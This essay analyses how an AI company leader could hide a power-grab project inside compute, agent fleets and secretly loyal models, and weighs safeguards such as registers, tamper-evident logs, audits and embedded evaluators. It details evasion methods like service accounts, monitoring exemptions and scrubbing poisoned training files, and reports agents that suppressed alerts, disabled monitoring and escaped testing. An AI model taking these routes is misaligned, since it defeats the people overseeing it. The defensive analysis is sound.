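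In the best-known case of AI company staff noticing how compute was allocated, a team did not get the chips it had been promised. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised share.

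These employees had unusually good evidence because OpenAI had published the figure, the chips were meant for them, and they knew how much they had requested and received. But the promise covered only the compute that the company had secured by July 2023, and it left open how much of that was due in any one year. The shortfall became public about ten months after the promise, when the team's leaders were leaving.

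Most of this doesn't hold for a secret project. Other teams have no published figure to compare with the computing power they receive. If a leader took 1% of the chips from each of 20 teams, a team that expected 1,000 would get 990. Its jobs would wait slightly longer in the queue, and a team leader who complained would be told, correctly, that everyone was short. Taking all the chips from one team would be riskier for the leader, because its members would ask where they had gone.

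Anthropic has since published figures that its staff can hold it to. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. According to the Business Times, Anthropic considered these figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Safety researchers could compare the share with their own experience and object if it fell. But somebody has to decide which work counts as safety. The hypothetical closed project on security research might well qualify, in which case the compute used for a plot would slightly raise the published safety share.

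### Three hundred extra agents

A small project would be easiest to hide among experiments. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and other research, and a much smaller part paid for the final training runs of its released models.

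Many people watch a final training run because the company's next product depends on it. An unexplained experiment is unremarkable, because there are many experiments and a lot of them lead nowhere. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August 2026. A closed project that took 1% of $5 billion a year would have $50 million, enough for about 300 jobs the size of Sumner's rewrite of Bun, which cost about $165,000.

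Agents are even harder to spot. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August. Mint gives the figure as about 30,000 on the company's most-used internal platform, so there may be others elsewhere. If the five members of the hypothetical security project each ran 60 agents there, roughly as many as Sumner used, their 300 agents would increase the number on the platform by 1%.

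No one would notice a 1% increase on a graph that was already rising. Anthropic hasn't published a daily growth rate, but OpenAI's figures give an idea of it. OpenAI's ratio of agent work to human work was below 1 before June and reached 3.1 by mid-August. If the ratio rose steadily from 1 to 3.1 over about 75 days, it grew by roughly 1.5% a day. At that pace, 300 extra agents on a platform of 30,000 would be less than one day's normal growth.

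Anthropic's monitoring would reveal more than the graph. If the project's agents behaved like all the others, about 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week would be theirs, and one of these would reach a human reviewer about every two weeks, or some 26 a year. A reviewer who considered them together might notice that several had nothing to do with software flaws, but different people might read them months apart. The project's members could also run their agents on a different platform or get an exemption from monitoring, as they did from the usual logging.

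The 300 agents are much more conspicuous if someone counts agents per person. Sumner's 64 agents cost about $15,000 a day at public prices. At OpenAI, the typical researcher now uses a little over $600 worth of agents a day at those prices, and one in ten uses more than $7,000 worth. Each of the five would therefore use about twice as much as it takes to be in the top tenth at OpenAI. They wouldn't be the only heavy users, since a few people often use such tools far more than the rest, but an analyst who listed the top users would see five people from one small team. The company wants researchers to save time with agents, though, so she might see their heavy use as a success.

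Staff also do not usually make such lists themselves. Anthropic went through internal records, including Slack messages, to measure how much of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI has sorted the work its researchers give to agents into categories such as designing, building and analysing. Both companies can therefore examine their employees' work in some detail. Neither was trying to find a leader's private project, and OpenAI acknowledges that its figures cover most but not all use of agents.

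A chief executive who expected someone to count the agents could make them harder to notice by running them under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Clusters have many of these accounts, for jobs such as nightly tests and backups, so the 300 agents would appear as one more automated task with an ordinary name. An infrastructure engineer could still find out who had created the account and which team was paying for it, if she had some reason to look into that account among all the others.

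## Whether closed projects can be overseen without being opened

The engineer would have a reason to look into that service account if the company kept a list of its closed projects and the account matched none of them. Staff could use such a list to check on closed projects without reading their files, and researchers have suggested several other safeguards that work this way. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to seizing power. But they think a leader acting alone could not remove government oversight or terms of service that the technology itself enforces. Most safeguards inside a company are weaker against a power grab by its leaders, because the people who run them report to the chief executive, who may be the one hiding something.

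### A list without contents

The US Defense Department keeps a central record of who has access to its secret programmes. A company could keep a simpler register of its closed projects and let all staff read it. An entry might give the project's number, its start date, who approved it, how many people are on it, when the newest member joined, how many chips it may use, and which outside reviewer can read its files. It would leave out the purpose and the codename.

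The hypothetical security project might be listed as project 14, approved by the chief executive, with five members, none added since March, and no outside reviewer. Colleagues couldn't tell from this what the five were doing, but they could see that nobody independent was checking, and they could ask for a reviewer without accusing anyone.

A chief executive who wants to hide a project's existence won't register it, so the register helps only if somebody compares it with records he didn't write. Suppose that jobs with restricted files use 5% of a cluster of 100,000 chips, and that registered projects account for 4.2%. The other 0.8%, or 800 chips, is being used for something that isn't on the register. An infrastructure engineer can find and prove this discrepancy without opening a file. It is also easier to establish whether a project is registered than what its purpose is. Google's privacy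 team had the same advantage over Dragonfly's engineers, because they had skipped a required review.

The chief executive could still register the project, fill in every field truthfully and pass the check. The register would also help spies a little, since a rival who saw a new project using a fifth of the company's chips would guess that a large training run had begun. The company could publish only the number of closed projects and show the details to a smaller group, but that group would be useless if the chief executive picked its members.

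### Approvals and logs

Banerjee and Aarne's rule that several people must approve any change to a dataset works best when the approvers judge independently. Suppose three people check each batch of training data, and each has a 40% chance of recognising that a batch would make the model favour the chief executive. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.6³, about 78%. If all three work for the head of security and have heard the same explanation, they will probably reach the same judgement, and the chance falls towards 40%.

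A company could choose approvers by lot so that the chief executive can't pick them. If 50 people are qualified and five of them belong to the plot, the chance that all three approvers drawn are plotters is 5/50 × 4/49 × 3/48, or about one in 2,000. The chief executive could demand a new draw whenever he disliked the result, but the people running the lottery would soon notice. He could also dismiss honest people from the pool, but their colleagues would notice that too.

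Whoever administers the software that enforces the rule can also usually override it in an emergency. A chief executive who has recruited that person can bypass the approvers, so people he doesn't control would have to see every override. The approvers also can't read everything. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of the changes to their training pipelines human experts review, and how they do it. If AI systems review the rest, a model already loyal to the chief executive could approve training data that makes its successor loyal to him too.

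Usage logs contain company secrets and private conversations, so few companies would let everyone read them. Many employees could still read an outline showing which account used which model, when and how heavily. The conversations could stay locked until, say, an independent director and an outside evaluator both agreed to open them.

If the chief executive later ordered someone to delete entries, a standard technique would expose the deletion. A program turns each entry into a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter, and includes that fingerprint in the next entry. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it. The company emails the latest one to all staff every morning. If somebody removes an entry from March, the later fingerprints no longer match the ones already emailed, and anyone who can read the log and has kept one of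 those emails can find the discrepancy.

Fingerprints can't protect entries that were never made, however, and 2026 brought signs that agents can escape monitoring. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the testers have not verified this.

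California said in a lawsuit that OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If an agent can do this unprompted, an executive could presumably tell one to do it. METR argued the same month that companies should protect monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

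### Models that refuse and models that report

A chief executive may ask an AI system for things they would never ask of a colleague. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to include rules against helping with coups in their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. The few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, include helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by considering whether people are gaining power by fair means or by fraud and coercion, whether courts and elections can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly.

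Anthropic is more cautious about reporting. It accepts that a model might be right to tell outsiders about serious wrongdoing without permission, but for now it wants Claude to rule this out because the model's judgement isn't reliable enough and mistakes would be harmful. Claude may still object or decline to continue. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. It also commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life, which is vaguer than Anthropic's rule about seizing control.

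It is reasonable for a model to be somewhat cautious about reporting suspected power grabs. Suppose it handles a million conversations a day and wrongly suspects a power grab in one out of every 100,000. That would produce ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and there would probably be no real plots, so calling the police each time would be absurd. Employees could read ten conversations a day, since Anthropic's reviewers already read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. But if those employees report to the chief executive, the chief executive could use the alarms to learn which requests to word more carefully.

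A leader attempting a power grab could avoid the models that refuse to help him. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and says that some models it trains for special purposes don't fully fit it. He could also ask for one of the guardrail-free versions that testers use. Even when a model refuses him, nobody else finds out unless the company records refusals where other people look.

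Davidson and colleagues propose a more promising rule, that AI systems doing AI research should refuse to bypass security or build secret loyalties into models. If these systems refused a chief executive who had automated the company's research, he would have to go back to asking engineers, any of whom could expose him. But researchers who study audits create secretly loyal models on purpose, so the rule needs an exception for them, and a plotter would apply for it.

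### Auditing the finished model

An audit for secret loyalties could catch a plot that everyone missed while it was under way. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden aim was to give whatever answers it believed would score highly with a reward model, an AI system that grades answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those quirks. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim, not just a list of habits.

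Four teams examined the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them could inspect its internal workings and its training data, and all three found its hidden aim. Between them, they analysed the model's internal activity, searched the data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and it missed the aim. Someone with that level of access may notice that the model adds chocolate to a recipe where it doesn't belong without learning why. The narrowly loyal models of 2026 got past the same kind of audit.

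A clean result from questioning a model, without other checks, should reassure people very little. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and questioning would expose one such loyalty in five. If the auditors find nothing, the chance is still about 0.8%. If auditors with access to the data and the model's internals would expose three in four, a clean result from them would lower the chance to about 0.25%.

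A real plot would be harder to find than the aim in this experiment, because the researchers gave three of the teams the real training data, whereas a chief executive could remove the incriminating files before auditors saw them. The auditors couldn't detect this from the size of the dataset. In Anthropic's experiment, 250 documents planted a backdoor, and removing that many would barely change the total. The company would need to fingerprint every file as the training software read it, and keep the fingerprints where the executive couldn't change them.

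The chief executive could also disguise the training examples, as in Phantom Transfer, so that auditors could read them and see nothing wrong. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine the training code as well, which would help if a plotter had added an unreported stage of training. But auditors who work for the chief executive can't insist on seeing code he wants to withhold.

### Evaluators inside the company

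Embedded evaluators have a better chance, because they have nearly as much access as employees but work for a different organization. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report on CNA. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, adds that Anthropic's staff are allowed to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, communications protected by lawyer–client privilege, and details of model architecture.

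METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified. METR (2025) had already reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, after seeing unredacted drafts, and found the redactions justified on balance. It also warned that its methods at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review, as a chief executive with a secret would.

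He could use Anthropic's exceptions too. A government agency's use of a model might count as customer data, legal advice about exempting a project from logging would be privileged, and a design that made the model's reasoning harder to read would count as architecture. None of these exceptions is suspicious in itself, and customers would have good reason to complain if there were no exception for their data.

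#### OpenAI's terms

In its summer pilot with METR and Redwood, OpenAI gave two researchers access to its internal code, documents and some technical staff. Somebody accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

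Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation says outright that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". The arrangements whose terms are public in most detail differ a good deal:

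| Arrangement | People and time | Talking to employees | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | As with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Anthropic has no veto; METR can comment on redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff | Broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; findings from conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
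| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Its own report, with nothing on internal-only models |

The rule on conversations would do the most harm in a power grab. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who suspected the chief executive of a power grab would therefore have to let the company know that she wanted to talk. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other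 employees.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors may investigate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz shares the complaint about access but welcomes the programme because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners.

Transluce has one protection that would still matter if OpenAI's chief executive were hiding something. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns there directly if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. It will also publicly report which requests for access OpenAI declined, so a chief executive could not keep a refusal secret.

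#### What they are looking for

These evaluators look for models that misbehave. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, according to an OpenAI description quoted by Mowshowitz. A secretly loyal model would be carrying out the intentions of the developer's chief executive, but some of the same tests might catch it because it would have to deceive everyone else. OpenAI also says it will give Apollo records of interventions in training, which should show an extra training stage if anyone recorded it.

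Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objected to the Anthropic arrangement in Global Security Mag: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, but Krell answered that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. AI agents can do some of the reading, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that their agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones. If evaluators used the company's own model, they might be relying on the model they were supposed to check.

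The best reply is that six evaluators don't need to examine every project if nobody can predict which ones they will choose. Suppose a register lists 200 closed projects and the evaluators examine one a week, chosen at random. In a year they would examine about 50, which gives them a 25% chance of examining any particular project. That might deter a plotter who needs three years, but it would do little against one who needs six months.

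Employees can also tell the evaluators where to look. In the earlier calculation, 100 colleagues each had a 0.5% yearly chance of working out and proving what was going on, which gave a 39% chance that at least one would succeed. An evaluator with access to the records can find the proof, so an employee need only describe a fragment. If that raised each person's chance to 2%, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87%. The 2% is a guess, and it assumes that people dare to talk. Some may be afraid to after the dismissals at OpenAI, where one of the three researchers had been the company's contact for METR.

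Six evaluators could notice that the same project had come up in three unrelated conversations, a pattern no single employee would see. This depends more on private access to staff than on the number of evaluators. Anthropic's terms allow this use of evaluators, while Apollo's make it difficult. A chief executive could still end the contract, but employees would see the evaluators leave, and the public would probably ask why.

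### What the law requires

Evaluators are working inside these companies at the companies' invitation, but three sets of rules already oblige developers to consider the risks of using models in-house. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

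The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state exempts them from its public records law. An employee can read the published framework, with redactions, but can read the reports only if her company shows them to her. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law sets a minimum standard for safeguards, so a company only has to describe its own plan and follow it.

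The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds only companies that sign it. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop or oversee other models. They must also describe their security measures and protect against insider threats. The AI Act also applies to companies that haven't signed, but it isn't explicit about whether it covers models used only in-house.

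#### Whether leaders count

Misuse by leaders fits badly into California's definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines it as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, and in which a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chief executive could use a model to defeat a bill or outmanoeuvre his directors without any of this happening. If he used it to hack a ministry, he could argue that the cyberattack clause didn't apply because he had supervised the attack himself. A lawyer might argue that a model secretly loyal to him had escaped its developer's control, since the developer is the company, not its chief executive. No court seems to have considered this argument.

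The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include serious effects on public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and a coup would surely qualify. But the Code names only four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A covert campaign to sway voters could count as harmful manipulation. A company would have to identify the danger from its own leaders without prompting, and those leaders have a say in what it identifies.

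*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* defines insider threats as employees or contractors who misuse, steal or maliciously alter models. That definition can cover a chief executive, who is usually an employee. But the evidence the paper recommends collecting includes security vetting and records of violations, which companies keep mainly on more junior staff. Honest staff could write an otherwise accurate report on insider threats that omits a chief executive's closed project because they had never heard of it.

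A government can also go to court. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their testing environment. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

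The claims about rogue agents are unproven, and nobody suggests that OpenAI's leaders were seeking power. A court, unlike any internal safeguard, can order a company to produce records even if its chief executive objects. But California already had a victim and a date to ask about, whereas a regulator looking for a secretly loyal model would probably have neither until an employee came forward.

These rules would be more useful to employees if companies had to publish more specific facts. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a company must disclose about its internal models. They would require companies to disclose which uses they prohibit and who has access. If a company stated that only its testers could use a model that has no guardrails, an administrator who had just created an account on it for the chief executive would know the statement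 was false.
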